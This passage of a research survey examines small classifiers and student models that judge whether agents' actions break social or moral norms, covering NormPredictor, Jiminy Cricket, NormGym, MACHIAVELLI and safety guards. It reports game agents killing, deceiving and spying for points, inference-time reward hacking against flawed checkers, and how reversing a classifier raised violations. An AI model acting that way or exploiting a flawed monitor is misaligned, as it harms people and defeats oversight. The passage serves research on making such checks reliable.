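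A student model that approved steps too readily might have done little harm on Touchdown anyway. The starting agent reached its destination 57.5% of the time, on routes averaging 34 steps. If a single wrong turn ruined a route, the agent must have chosen correctly at about 98% of steps. The true figure is lower where an agent can turn back, but most of its steps were probably sound. GPT-4 listed far fewer steps than that. Much of the student's disagreement with GPT-4 may therefore have been about which sound steps to list, and imitating a sound step that GPT-4 left out does no harm.

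A norm filter would often be in the same position, since most of a household agent's actions are harmless. But a filter that approves nearly everything would also let the rare violation through.

The critic's accuracy made a clearer difference. In the hand check, GPT-4's marks were right for all 22 steps it listed on ALFWorld, 38 of 49 on ScienceWorld and 22 of 27 on Touchdown. Llama 2 70B listed many more steps, and over half of its marks were wrong, often because it counted opening cupboards and drawers as progress. Replacing GPT-4's feedback with Llama's lowered task completion from 64.1% to 56.0% on ALFWorld, below the agent trained only on demonstrations, and from 59.7% to 56.5% on Touchdown. Completion barely changed on ScienceWorld. So on two of the three benchmarks, copying a critic's overly permissive marks lowered completion more than the student's disagreements with GPT-4 did.

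Zhong and colleagues also trained FLAN-T5 to estimate how promising an ALFWorld situation was, using situations reached by an agent acting at random. On situations reached by better agents, which followed an expert part of the time, its estimates had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4 with the true values. Spreading the training examples evenly over good and bad situations raised this to 0.65–0.75, and training on the better agents' situations raised it to 0.78–0.85. A student can therefore become less accurate as the policy improves, even if the policy only imitates.

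### When the student also explains

In a second experiment, GPT-4 also explained why each listed step had helped, and the student learned to write the explanation after its verdict. Agreement fell from 93.2 to 92.0 on ALFWorld, from 83.7 to 82.5 on ScienceWorld and from 43.9 to 42.5 on Touchdown. Zhong and colleagues consider these losses insignificant and were surprised that they were so small. The explanations also required more output from GPT-4.

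Other researchers have had better results with explanations. In *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025), models trained to grade conversations using both labels and explanations consistently beat models trained on labels alone, across six datasets. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) found that the benefit depends on the training method, and that the best method kept a strong focus on the label. The student in Language Feedback Models may have lacked that focus. It gives a one-word verdict followed by a sentence of explanation, so if every word counted equally, most of the training went into the wording of the explanation.

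The student writes "yes" before it gives a reason, so the reason cannot change the verdict. The reason mainly helps a person reviewing the data. If a student approved opening a letter "because the envelope was already open", a reviewer could immediately spot the inherited error, which a bare "yes" would hide. But even a plausible reason may not be what produced the verdict.

### NormPredictor: naming the norm before the agent acts

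In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) built 550 simulated scenes in which an agent can reach an everyday goal by either following or breaking a social norm. The instruction never mentions the norm. In one scene, a friend asks the agent, a guest in his house, to help find his ball. The agent can point out where it is, or walk into a private bedroom and take it. The large models GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro planned the agent's actions. Across the three models, the agent reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and complied with the norm in 24.7%.

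NormPredictor is a small model meant to close that gap. Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen3-VL-2B, an open model with about two billion parameters that reads images and text. They generated 1,100 first-person pictures, 100 for each of the benchmark's eleven types of task, and gave each one to GPT-5.4 with the goal and the norm that applied. For each picture, GPT-5.4 wrote two sentences describing the scene and the norm. In a published example, the speaker is lost on a waterfront path, sees two people talking and a third standing alone, and concludes that it should ask the third for directions or wait. The researchers checked every description and trained NormPredictor to produce it from the picture alone.

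The researchers had told GPT-5.4 the answer, so it did not act as a critic in the usual sense. *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025) uses a similar arrangement for classifiers, in which a large model receives the correct label and writes a short justification that must not reveal it. Telling GPT-5.4 the norm removes one source of inherited error, since it does not have to work out which norm applies. But someone must know the right norm for every training picture. GPT-5.4 may also write as if the picture made the norm obvious when it doesn't, and the student would then learn to assert norms without evidence in the picture.

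During a test, NormPredictor takes the agent's view and goal and writes a short statement of the relevant norm, which is added to the planner's prompt as text. The planner, Gemini 3 Pro in this experiment, gets no training or reward and can ignore the statement.

One of the researchers read all 550 statements and judged 67.3% correct, meaning that they named the right norm and didn't advise against following it. Accuracy was 100% for giving priority to an elderly person and 94% for staying out of private rooms. Two of the hardest tasks were leaving other people's belongings alone (40%), which is the task closest to the sealed letter, and waiting in a queue (34%).

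With these statements, Gemini's compliance rose from 21.6% to 50.2%. An earlier version of the paper, which named a GPT-4o-series model as the writer of the training descriptions, reported a rise from 26.7% to 50.0%. Other results in that version put the gain in context:

| What Gemini 3 Pro received (earlier version) | Complied with the norm | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about norms | 26.7% | 77.3% |
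| Five general norms from a database | 24.5% | 83.6% |
| NormPredictor's statement | 50.0% | 76.2% |
| A person's description of the relevant evidence | 67.1% | 67.5% |
| A person's statement of the rule | 70.7% | 71.6% |

The small model produced about half the improvement that a human-written rule did, with almost no loss in task performance. Norms from the database, which holds more than 150,000 entries, produced no improvement. Gemini seems to have lacked guidance on which norm applied rather than information about the norms themselves.

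NormPredictor stated the norm correctly in 67.3% of scenes, but Gemini complied in 50.2%, so in at least 17% of scenes Gemini broke the norm despite receiving a correct statement of it. In other scenes, Gemini followed the norm but failed at the task. In the earlier version, it both complied and reached the goal in only 16% of the private-room scenes.

The training pictures came from a different source than the test scenes but covered the same eleven types of task. The results therefore don't show whether NormPredictor could name a norm it had never seen in training. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) gives reason to doubt that it could, noting that step-level reward models for one domain often fail to generalize to other tasks or environments.

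### A verdict or a statement of the norm

A verdict applies to one action, so the student must judge every step. A statement such as "do not read other people's letters" can cover many actions, including some missing from the training data. A student might approve holding an envelope up to a lamp if it had never seen an example of this, but a planner that had just read the statement could work out that this breaks the rule. NormPredictor can also give its advice before the agent acts, whereas a reward comes afterward.

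For this to work, the agent has to understand language and act on what it reads. The small networks that play NetHack in Motif and ONI could not use a written norm. To train such an agent, a developer needs a numerical reward, and would have to add a second model to score each action against the norm. That model could make student errors of its own.

Zhao and colleagues never trained their planner on NormPredictor's output, so the planner couldn't learn to exploit it. This makes the design safer than a learned reward, but it also means their results don't show how reliable the advice would be if an agent were trained against it.

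Developers can also train the adviser. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) describes a four-billion-parameter critic that gives an agent written advice and is rewarded when the agent completes its task. Its training needs no step-by-step labels, and after training with one agent model, the critic improved three others. For norms, task outcome alone would be the wrong reward, because an adviser rewarded for each correctly filed letter could learn to recommend reading the letters even when a norm forbids it. The reward would also have to include compliance, which some judge would have to measure.

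A stated norm may resolve borderline cases less fully than a verdict does. For example, "Do not read other people's letters" leaves open whether the agent may glance at a letter lying unfolded on the desk. A student trained on verdicts has to judge the glance acceptable or not, even if it judges wrongly, while a student like NormPredictor can output the right norm and leave the planner to work out whether it covers the glance.

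## Jiminy Cricket: what a classifier's mistakes cost when the true labels are known

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) ran the same agent in 25 text adventure games with a small moral classifier and then with the true labels. This comparison shows how much better the agent would have done with a classifier that made no mistakes. The results from Motif, ONI and Language Feedback Models can't show this, because they had no list of correct verdicts for everything an agent might do.

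The games date from the 1980s, and the player types commands such as "open mailbox". A team of students learned the games' programming language and spent six months reading over 400,000 lines of source code, marking each line where the player does something morally significant. Each mark records whether the act is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder gets a 3, theft a 2, and invading someone's privacy a 1, so opening the sealed letter would probably get a 1. An agent's immorality score is the sum of the severity ratings for its bad acts affecting others in one episode. The games' own points are a poor guide to morality, since 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral when experts played by the most direct route.

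The classifier was RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model that is small by current standards. It learned from ETHICS, a collection of short scenarios with human moral judgments, rather than from a larger model's verdicts, so the study doesn't test distillation. It isolates the damage a small model's own errors can do, since the classifier couldn't inherit any from a larger one.

### How the classifier changes a choice

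The agent extends an earlier system called CALM, in which the language model GPT-2 suggests commands at each step. Another network gives each command a Q-value, an estimate of the future game points that will follow from it. The agent then picks a command at random, with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$. Hendrycks and colleagues used the classifier for policy shaping, lowering some of the Q-values before this choice:

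$$Q'(c,a) = Q(c,a) - \gamma \cdot \mathbf{1}[f(a) > \tau]$$

Here $c$ is the situation, $a$ the command and $f(a)$ the classifier's score for how immoral the command is. The bracketed term equals 1 if the score exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. In the paper, γ is 10 and τ is 0.39.

Suppose the agent can read the letter, with a Q-value of 3, or put it in the tray, with a Q-value of 2. Without the classifier, it reads the letter 73% of the time. If the classifier scores "I read letter." at 0.60, the Q-value for reading falls to −7, and the agent reads about one letter in 8,000. If the score is 0.35, the rate stays at 73%. If the classifier flags both commands, both Q-values fall by 10, and the rate is again 73%. So γ = 10 effectively bans a flagged command only when the list includes another command that the classifier does not flag.

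The classifier receives only the word "I" and the command, so its input is "I take lamp." whether the player is at home or stealing from a stranger's house. Some of the errors therefore come from missing context rather than from the model's size.

To choose the threshold, the researchers had GPT-2 suggest 100 commands at each step of the expert playthroughs. They then used the true labels to find the score at which the classifier would wrongly flag 10% of the harmless commands. A developer without true labels could not set the threshold this way. A 10% error rate can also mean that the classifier bans more harmless commands than immoral ones. In a hypothetical set of 100 commands, if 5 are immoral and the classifier catches 2 of them, it also bans 9 or 10 harmless ones.

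On these commands, the classifier scored a randomly chosen immoral command higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What the mistakes cost

| How the agent was steered | Immorality score | Game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Policy shaping, classifier with threshold | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Policy shaping, classifier's raw score | 2.42 | 3.08% |
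| Policy shaping, true labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Reward shaping, classifier with threshold | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Reward shaping, true labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |

Policy shaping lowered the immorality score by 3.00 points with the true labels and by 1.23 points with the classifier. The classifier therefore achieved about 41% of the reduction possible with true labels, and its mistakes account for the other 59%.

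The paper's text reports a 64% reduction in immorality, with lower immorality scores in 23 of the 25 games, but its results table shows a 39% reduction and lower scores in 22 games. Just over half of the reduction came from two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, where the unsteered agent behaved unusually badly. Across the other 23, the classifier lowered immorality by about 26%.

A later rerun supports the lower overall figure. Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, repeated each experiment five times and counted harmful acts without weighting them by seriousness. The classifier reduced harm by 37%, from 2.35 to 1.48.

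The small loss of progress is weak evidence about more capable agents, because none of these agents completed even 4% of the games. Expert play that finished the games had an average immorality score of 14.12, so winning appears to require some acts labeled as bad. A more capable agent would run into the ban more often, both when the classifier is right and when it wrongly blocks a command needed to continue.

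Agents now get much further. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on the same games, and GPT-5 made 37.8% progress without hints and 70.0% with them. The paper measured progress and harm differently, so its figures aren't comparable with those from 2021, and it did not test a moral classifier.

A single immorality score can also hide which mistakes a classifier makes. Hendrycks and colleagues tried another version of RoBERTa, trained to estimate how pleasant a situation is. It was worse than the moral classifier at picking out immoral commands (59.4% against 72.5%) and left the agent with a higher immorality score, 2.44. But the most serious acts, such as killing a person, contributed 0.040 points per episode, less than the 0.054 under the moral classifier. Such acts were so rare that the difference may be chance. Still, a developer who cared mainly about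 preventing the worst acts could pick the wrong classifier by looking only at the total.

### Why the raw score did worse than a threshold

When Hendrycks and colleagues subtracted 10 times the classifier's raw score from each Q-value, the agent behaved worse and made less progress than with the threshold, even though a raw score seems to contain more information than a yes or no. They attribute the worse results to noise in the scores.

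Suppose the classifier scores two harmless commands, "I open door." at 0.05 and "I take lamp." at 0.25. With the threshold, neither Q-value changes. With the raw scores, the first falls by 0.5 and the second by 2.5, which makes the agent about seven times less likely to take the lamp relative to opening the door. Meaningless differences like this affect nearly every choice. The raw scores also do too little to separate immoral commands from harmless ones. If a harmless command scores 0.35 and an immoral one 0.45, their penalties differ by only 1 point with the raw scores, but by 10 with the threshold.

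The threshold works better here because the classifier's score contains some information about which side of the line a command is on, but small differences in the score are mostly noise. The raw score might do better with a better classifier. A smaller γ might also help, but every experiment used 10. The threshold also has a drawback in borderline cases, where errors tend to be concentrated, because a command at 0.38 goes unpunished while one at 0.40 is effectively forbidden.

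### Reward shaping with perfect labels

Reward shaping subtracted 0.5 from the reward each time the agent did something marked as immoral. Even with true labels, it produced an immorality score of 1.26, almost ten times the 0.13 from policy shaping with the same labels.

A ban takes effect the first time the agent considers an act, while a penalty works only after the agent has committed the act, lost the points and learned to expect the loss in similar situations. The comparison is uneven, though, because the half-point penalty is far milder than a ban worth 10. A larger penalty might have closed some of the gap.

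Developers often use student models to supply a reward. If an agent trained this way still breaks norms, the student's errors may not be the cause, since here an agent trained with perfect labels kept misbehaving. Reward shaping has advantages over policy shaping, though. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the penalty can take an action's consequences into account, whereas policy shaping has to judge the action beforehand. Policy shaping also requires the classifier to keep running for as long as the agent acts.

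### How true the true labels are

The agent with true labels was graded on the same labels that steered it, so its near-perfect score was almost guaranteed. That score doesn't show whether people would agree with the labels. Two of the original annotators agreed on the broad category in all 42 scenarios they both labelled. Ammanabrolu and colleagues then showed crowd workers 210 labelled moments from the games, each with the preceding 15 turns. The workers agreed with the label on whether the act was good or bad 67% of the time.

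Context probably explains part of the gap. The annotators marked an act as bad if it was bad in some respect, even if the circumstances might justify it, while the workers judged what had happened in the story. The workers also disagreed with each other in 17% of comparisons. The 59% lost to the classifier's mistakes is therefore measured against one team's labelling rules, and other people may accept some of the verdicts counted as mistakes.

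### Related agents, one of them distilled

Ammanabrolu and colleagues also built an agent for these games that does use distillation. Their large model was Delphi, which has 11 billion parameters and was trained on 1.7 million human moral judgments. They used Delphi to rate the example commands for training a 117-million-parameter command generator, instead of running Delphi at every step. Commands that Delphi rated as bad got less weight in training, so the small model learned to suggest fewer harmful commands rather than to make moral judgments.

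This agent had a harm score of 1.26 and completed 3.76% of the games, compared with 1.48 and 3.39% for the RoBERTa agent. Some of the improvement in progress probably came from additional training data. Since no agent consulted the full Delphi model at every step, the experiment doesn't show how much was lost in distillation. Adding reward shaping with a smaller version of Delphi raised the agent's harm score to 1.53 and lowered its progress to 2.45%.

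One comparison suggests how much a classifier's performance depends on the commands it has to judge. Harm rose from 1.48 to 2.16 when the RoBERTa classifier stayed the same but the generator was trained on the additional data. The new generator may have suggested more harmful commands, or commands that the classifier judged less accurately. No run used the new generator without a classifier, so the two explanations can't be separated.

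Al Nahian and colleagues tested a "normative prior" in their small text worlds. This was another classifier trained on human material, a children's comic strip about a well-behaved boy and a badly behaved one. It reached up to 90% accuracy on the comic, but in the text worlds its average scores were on the approving side for "shoot robbers" and "make fun of others" and on the disapproving side for "go north". In the superhero world, one of the three sets of phrasings reversed some verdicts, and the agent trained on that set learned a mixture of good and bad behaviour.

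Two of the agents multiplied the task reward by the classifier's output, so they received no moral signal on any step where the task reward was zero. In a simulated post office, where helping a customer earned no reward and made the agent lose a later one, these agents almost never helped. The agent with policy shaping helped much more often, but its task score was about 40% of the highest observed.

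### NormGym: learning to judge without learning to comply

Labelling source code by hand took six months, and the labels were still open to dispute. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by using invented norms. An agent enters a simulated café, bank or library with one hidden, arbitrary rule, such as leaving only by the left door or queuing in a zigzag. Anyone can break the rule, but a red X then marks them for one step. Each rule is a formula, so the environment can label every move exactly.

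The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, to judge whether another agent's move would break the hidden rule. On rules it had not seen in training, its accuracy rose from 53.4% to 79.9%. But when the trained model itself had to act in the community, it completed its task without a violation in 0.0% of episodes, the same as before training.

That zero is partly because the model was bad at the task. Its task score, which gives half credit for reaching one of two goals, was 23.5% both before and after training. The model might have broken fewer rules but never finished the task without breaking any, and the published success rate would not show that improvement.

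Training on a mixture of judging moves and choosing permitted ones raised clean completions to 13.7%, compared with 2.0% for training on choosing alone. Both models had the same starting point, so the comparison is fair, but each was tested on only 51 episodes (three for each of 17 test rules), so the percentages represent seven clean completions and one. These results don't count against using a separate student model, which only has to judge, but they suggest that teaching an agent to recognize violations may not be enough to make it avoid them.

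Li and colleagues also tested exact penalties in the reward. For each rule, they trained a small network from scratch, giving it 10 points for each of two goals and deducting 20 for a violation and 5 for a collision. Without the penalties, its task score was 100%, and it finished without a violation in 6.7% of episodes. With them, its task score fell to 10.7%, and the share of episodes it finished without a violation rose only to 8.0%. It waited on 55% of its steps and did nothing but wait in 19% of episodes.

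Even with the penalty, an agent that obeyed the rule and finished would have earned far more than one that did nothing. The network probably failed to find that better policy because moving often lost it many points early in training, while waiting lost only 0.1 points a step. So a penalty with no labelling errors can still produce an agent that does almost nothing.

GPT-5.6 Sol finished without a violation in 90.7% of episodes when the researchers stated the rule, but in only 44.0% when it had to infer the rule.

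## MACHIAVELLI: ethical classifiers trained on a game benchmark's labels

NormGym avoided hand-labelling by inventing its own norms. *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used ordinary moral norms and had GPT-4 write the labels. Its benchmark, MACHIAVELLI, has 134 choose-your-own-adventure games in which the player reads a scene and picks one of a few written actions. Clark (2023) reports in *Import AI 324* that the games contain 572,322 scenes and 2,861,610 annotations, or five per scene. The labels mark thirteen kinds of wrongdoing, including killing, deception, stealing and spying, as well as harm to other characters' well-being and four kinds of power-seeking.

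### Who wrote the labels

Later descriptions disagree about how the labels were made. Clark quotes Pan and colleagues' finding that individual GPT-4 labels correlated better with a set of gold labels, or reference answers, than the average crowdworker's did. *porting machiavelli to inspect*, a 2026 account of re-implementing the benchmark, also says that a language model wrote the annotations and that people wrote the gold labels used to check them. But in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues describe the annotations they used as the combined work of a set of experts, and mention leaving out training examples on which crowdworkers disagreed.

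Most likely, people labelled a sample and GPT-4 labelled every scene. Grading an agent requires a label for every scene it might reach, and Jiminy Cricket's annotators needed six months for only 25 games. A language model makes labelling at this scale affordable. At the late-2026 prices used for NetHack, one short verdict per scene would cost about $57 from Claude Haiku 5.5 or $4,600 from GPT-6.2 Astra. Asking several questions about each scene would multiply the cost.

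If GPT-4 wrote the labels, it is the critic, and the classifiers that Mujtaba and colleagues trained on them are student models. Both the classifiers and the agents are then scored against the critic's labels. This scoring penalizes only the errors a student introduces itself, because any error it inherited from the critic is also in the labels.

The benchmark's labels may also be stricter than a reasonable player would be. *porting machiavelli to inspect* tested recent Claude models on the benchmark and found that they often did no better than a player choosing at random. Opus did worse than random on vandalism, and Sonnet did worse on spying. Some of this may be noise, since each model played each game at most once. But one of the games is called *Undercover Agent*, and playing it presumably involves some spying.

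### The artificial conscience

Pan and colleagues also trained agents with an "artificial conscience", a classifier used with the same kind of threshold penalty as in Jiminy Cricket. The classifier is a version of DeBERTa, a small language model, and scores immorality, harm to well-being and power-seeking. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, report that its training data came from the commonsense morality part of ETHICS. Humans labelled that data, which was also used to train Jiminy Cricket's classifier, so this part of the conscience was not trained on GPT-4's labels. The commonsense labels only separate wrong acts from acceptable ones, so the power score presumably needed other data.

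In the original experiments, the conscience made the agent behave better in ten of the thirteen categories and worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. Swoboda and Lauwaert suggest that ETHICS doesn't clearly label white lies and lies of omission as wrong, whereas MACHIAVELLI counts both as deception. If they are right, the conscience could have learned its training labels perfectly and still failed on deception, because the benchmark's labels follow a different standard.

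### Mixing the agent's choices with the classifier's

Mujtaba and colleagues added the classifiers only after training their agents. They chose ten of the benchmark's 30 test games and trained a separate agent on each for 50,000 steps, rewarding only game points. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of ModernBERT, another small language model, for each kind of violation and power-seeking, using scenes from the training games. Each classifier reads the scene as well as the action, whereas Swoboda and Lauwaert describe the conscience as reading only the word "I" followed by the action.

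When the agent plays, its choices come from a mixture of two sets of probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{RL}(a) + \alpha\,P_{attribute}(a)$$

$P_{RL}$ comes from the trained agent's estimates of future points. $P_{attribute}$ comes from the classifier, which gives each action a raw score $C(a)$ that rises with the likelihood of a violation. $P_{attribute}$ is proportional to $e^{-C(a)}$, so actions more likely to be violations get lower probabilities. The developer sets α between 0, which leaves the agent unchanged, and 1, which uses only the classifier.

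In one scene that Mujtaba and colleagues reproduce, the player stands over a wounded man and can snap his neck or take his supplies and leave him alive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trained agent would kill him 90% of the time, and that the killing classifier scores killing him at 2 and sparing him at −2. Based on the classifier's scores alone, the probability of killing him would be 1.8%. At α = 0.5, the agent kills him 46% of the time.

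Even a perfect classifier couldn't bring that below 45%, because the mixture always keeps at least (1 − α) times the agent's original probability. The classifier can effectively ban an action only when α is close to 1, whereas Jiminy Cricket's penalty of 10 nearly banned flagged actions whenever an unflagged alternative existed.

Using several classifiers at once weakens each of them further, because the method averages their probabilities. If ten classifiers scored the scene, with killing and physical harm both at 1.8% and the other eight at a neutral 50%, the average would be 40%. The agent would kill the man two times in five even at α = 1. The main experiments avoid this problem by using one classifier at a time. A household agent with a list of norms would need a rule that lets one very low probability outweigh several neutral ones.

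### Why most alarms are false

Across all fifteen classifiers, accuracy averaged 88.8% and recall, the share of real violations that the classifier flagged, averaged 89.6%. The averages cover a wide range:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Recall | F1 | Flagged actions that were violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 95.1% | 96.3% | 61.3 | 45% |
| Deception | 90.6% | 85.3% | 43.5 | 29% |
| Killing | 92.5% | 94.2% | 20.3 | 11% |
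| Trespassing | 93.5% | 96.6% | 13.4 | 7% |
| Stealing | 91.6% | 97.6% | 11.7 | 6% |
| Unfairness | 67.0% | 66.7% | 2.6 | 1% |

The last column follows from recall and F1. Its figures are low because violations are rare. Take 1,000 actions of which 5%, or 50, are violations. A classifier with 90% recall flags 45 of them. If it also flags 11% of the 950 harmless actions, that adds about 104 false alarms. Only 45 of the 149 or so flagged actions, about 30%, are violations. In general, for a violation rate $p$, recall $R$ and false-alarm rate $F$, the share is

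$$\frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)F}$$

For trespassing, Mujtaba and colleagues had about 100 positive examples and nearly 20,000 negative ones, or roughly one in 200. A program that never flagged anything would be useless, yet it would be about 99.5% accurate on that data, compared with 93.5% for the trained classifier. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a classifier for any norm that people rarely break, including most norms worth enforcing.

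The false alarms come partly from the training data. The researchers trained each classifier on equal numbers of violations and harmless actions so that it would not learn to overlook violations, which are rare in the games. This raises recall, but it also leads the classifier to predict violations far more often than they occur. The researchers accept the false alarms as the lesser risk because a false alarm in these games mostly makes the agent more cautious.

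### What false alarms do to the task

The mixing rule makes some false alarms harmless. Adding the same amount to every action's score in a scene leaves $P_{attribute}$ unchanged, so a violent scene has no effect if it shifts every option's score equally. False alarms do harm when the classifier rates one harmless option as worse than another. If the story can only advance through the option rated worse, the agent loses about half its chance of advancing at α = 0.5, by the same arithmetic as for the wounded man.

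Like the raw scores in Jiminy Cricket, the rule can also distort choices when the classifier flags none of the actions as a violation. If two harmless actions score −4 and −2, or estimated violation probabilities of about 2% and 12%, $P_{attribute}$ assigns a probability of 88% to the first action and 12% to the second.

Small disturbances add up over a long story. Mixing in this way is equivalent to letting the classifier choose the action in each scene with probability α. Suppose a goal takes ten correct choices between two options, and the classifier picks correctly half the time by chance. An otherwise perfect agent then makes all ten correctly with a probability of 35% at α = 0.2 and 6% at α = 0.5.

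### Points and violations

Mujtaba and colleagues report points as a percentage of those available in each game. For violations, they divide an agent's count by the average count of a player who picks actions at random, and multiply by 100. A score of 162 means 62% more violations than random play. A score of 100 does not indicate good conduct, since a random player in these games still lies, steals and kills. The score counts violations per playthrough, so an agent can also lower it by reaching an ending sooner.

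| Agent | Points | All violations | Deception | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points alone | 29.7% | 162.1 | 141.8 | 162.2 |
| Trained with a conscience | 27.7% | 105.7 | 98.4 | 102.3 |
| Classifier added, α = 0.5 | 15.6% | 100.1 | 78.9 | 101.0 |
| Classifier alone, α = 1.0 | 11.9% | 94.7 | 64.6 | 50.4 |
| Oracle with the true labels | 13.1% | 82.3 | 33.8 | 30.4 |

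In the rows for the added classifier and the oracle, the deception figure comes from an agent that was avoiding deception and the killing figure from one that was avoiding killing. "All violations" averages over agents that each avoided one thing. The agent with a conscience is the same agent in every column, so the figures for single violations flatter the added classifiers in comparison. (For physical harm at α = 0.5, the paper gives both 85 and 104. The first fits the results at neighbouring values of α.)

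At α = 1.0, the classifier cuts killing to half the random rate and deception to about two-thirds. But the agent earns no more points than a random player, because nothing it learned about the game affects its choices. The oracle, which picks actions by their true labels to minimize violations, has no false alarms and still earns only 13.1%. So false alarms explain little of the loss in points at α = 1.0, and most of it comes from ignoring what the agent learned about the game. False alarms may matter more at α = 0.5, but measuring their share of the loss would require an agent that mixes in true labels at that strength, and the experiments don't include one.

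Agents that avoided killing or physical harm tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying is the alternative to fighting in many scenes.

### How much of the improvement comes from the classifier

Mujtaba and colleagues ran the same method in reverse, setting the classifiers to encourage violations, and the results cast doubt on the headline reduction. These are their figures for the agent trained on points alone:

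| | Total violations | Deception | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 162.1 | 141.8 | 29.7% |
| α = 0.2, discouraging violations | 106.0 | 92.5 | 19.2% |
| α = 0.2, encouraging violations | 107.8 | 111.5 | 19.3% |
| α = 0.8, discouraging violations | 96.4 | 70.6 | 13.0% |
| α = 0.8, encouraging violations | 109.8 | 158.8 | 14.4% |

At α = 0.2, total violations fell by 56 points when the classifiers were used to discourage them and by 54 points when the classifiers were used to encourage them. Nearly all of the fall must therefore come from something other than the classifiers' moral judgement. The researchers suggest that the agent already committed so many violations that there was little room for more, and that false alarms weakened the steering. That could explain why violations didn't rise, but not why they fell by a third.

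A likelier explanation is that any interference makes the agent worse at pursuing points, and pursuing points in these games leads to violations. Pan and colleagues chose the 30 test games because reward-maximizing agents behaved badly in them. The average may also depend on very few games. For killing, the plain agent's mean was 162 with a standard deviation of 190 across the ten games. Nine games at about 102 and one at about 700 would produce those figures. If the agent had settled into a long route with many killings in one game, a few random choices might have been enough to divert it.

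The fair way to measure a classifier's influence is to compare the results of discouraging and encouraging the same act. For deception, the gap is 19 points at α = 0.2 and 88 at α = 0.8. The classifier therefore does control its target when it has most of the weight, but at that weight the agent has lost more than half its game points.

### Applying the classifier only after training

In this method, the agent finishes learning before it encounters the classifier, so the classifier's scores never affect its policy. The agent therefore can't learn which wordings or acts the classifier wrongly allows, as an agent trained on a student's reward can.

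A violation that the classifier misses can still become more common as soon as the developer switches the classifier on. Suppose an agent would open the sealed letter 80% of the time, hold it up to a lamp 5% of the time and put it in the tray 15% of the time. The classifier scores opening the letter at 2, but it misses the violation in using the lamp and scores both other actions at −2. The classifier therefore splits nearly all its probability equally between the lamp and the tray, and at α = 0.5 the agent uses the lamp 27% of the time. This increase happens without the policy learning anything about the classifier's weakness, because penalizing one violation moves some of its probability to another that the classifier misses.

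A robotics experiment found that such mistakes become more frequent as a fixed policy offers its checker more options. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot policy propose up to 75 short movements at a time in a simulator. A checker with deliberately added errors scored them for safety and progress. The researchers chose the movement with the most progress from those the checker predicted to be safe, but the number of unsafe choices still rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. Having more candidates made it more likely that an unsafe one would look safe and score well. Language models show a similar effect, which *Whether or Where?* and related work study. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that for a broad class of selection methods, true quality inevitably rises at first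 and then declines as selection by a flawed score gets stronger.

MACHIAVELLI agents are less exposed to this problem because each scene offers only a few actions and the mixture draws among them at random instead of always taking the one with the top score. Khattar and colleagues found that drawing at random in proportion to such scores reduced violations from 9.5% to 7.2% of episodes for one kind of checker error, though it helped less for another. Across all tasks and error types, using a flawed checker to choose among 75 candidates was still slightly better than using none, lowering violations from 10.3% of episodes to 9.1%, compared with 4.5% for a perfect checker.

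An agent trained without the classifier can't learn to work within its limits, whereas one trained with it can look for a route through the story that earns points without triggering it. Trained on points alone, the agent heads for the scenes that earn the most, and may reach one where every action that earns points, or every available action, is a violation. When the classifier then forces a different choice, the agent can end up in parts of the game that it rarely saw in training and plays badly.

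The results fit this account. At α = 0.2, the agent with the added classifier had almost the same total violations as the agent trained with a conscience (106.0 against 105.7), but it earned 19.2% of the available points instead of 27.7%. The two methods differ in more than timing, since the conscience also uses another model and acts only above a threshold, while the added classifier influences every choice. When Mujtaba and colleagues mixed their classifiers into the conscience-trained agent at α = 0.2, its points fell from 27.7% to 18.3%, while its violations fell only from 105.7 to 104.0. Much of the loss in points seems to come from the mixing, and a rule that acted only when the classifier's score was high might keep more of them.

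In return, developers can change the norm or its strength without retraining the agent, and training took several hours per game. Anyone else who controls the classifier can do the same. By reversing the classifier at α = 0.8, the researchers raised the conscience-trained agent's deception score from 98 to 162 and its killing score from 102 to 163. These scores are about as high as those of an agent trained without a conscience, or higher.

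## Small safety classifiers: accuracy near the line between allowed and forbidden

Companies that run chatbots often screen messages with a guard, a classifier that reads the text and decides whether to let it through. Guards don't train agents, but like a norm student, they sort descriptions into allowed and forbidden, and researchers have measured closely how much accuracy guards lose when made smaller or faster. Averages often make the loss look small. *GLiGuard* (2026), for example, describes a guard with 300 million parameters that comes within 1.4 F1 points of the best of several much larger ones and can answer in 26 milliseconds. The loss is easier to see on prompts close to the line between allowed and forbidden.

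### One teacher and students of several sizes

*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train a safety classifier that runs without a graphics processor. The researchers used Llama Guard 3, Meta's 8-billion-parameter safety classifier, to label about 97,000 prompts as safe or as one of seven kinds of harm, which took about eight hours. They trained student models of several sizes on these labels and tested them on 6,361 prompts whose labels came from elsewhere. The test therefore counts mistakes copied from Llama Guard as errors, whereas a test of agreement with Llama Guard would not.

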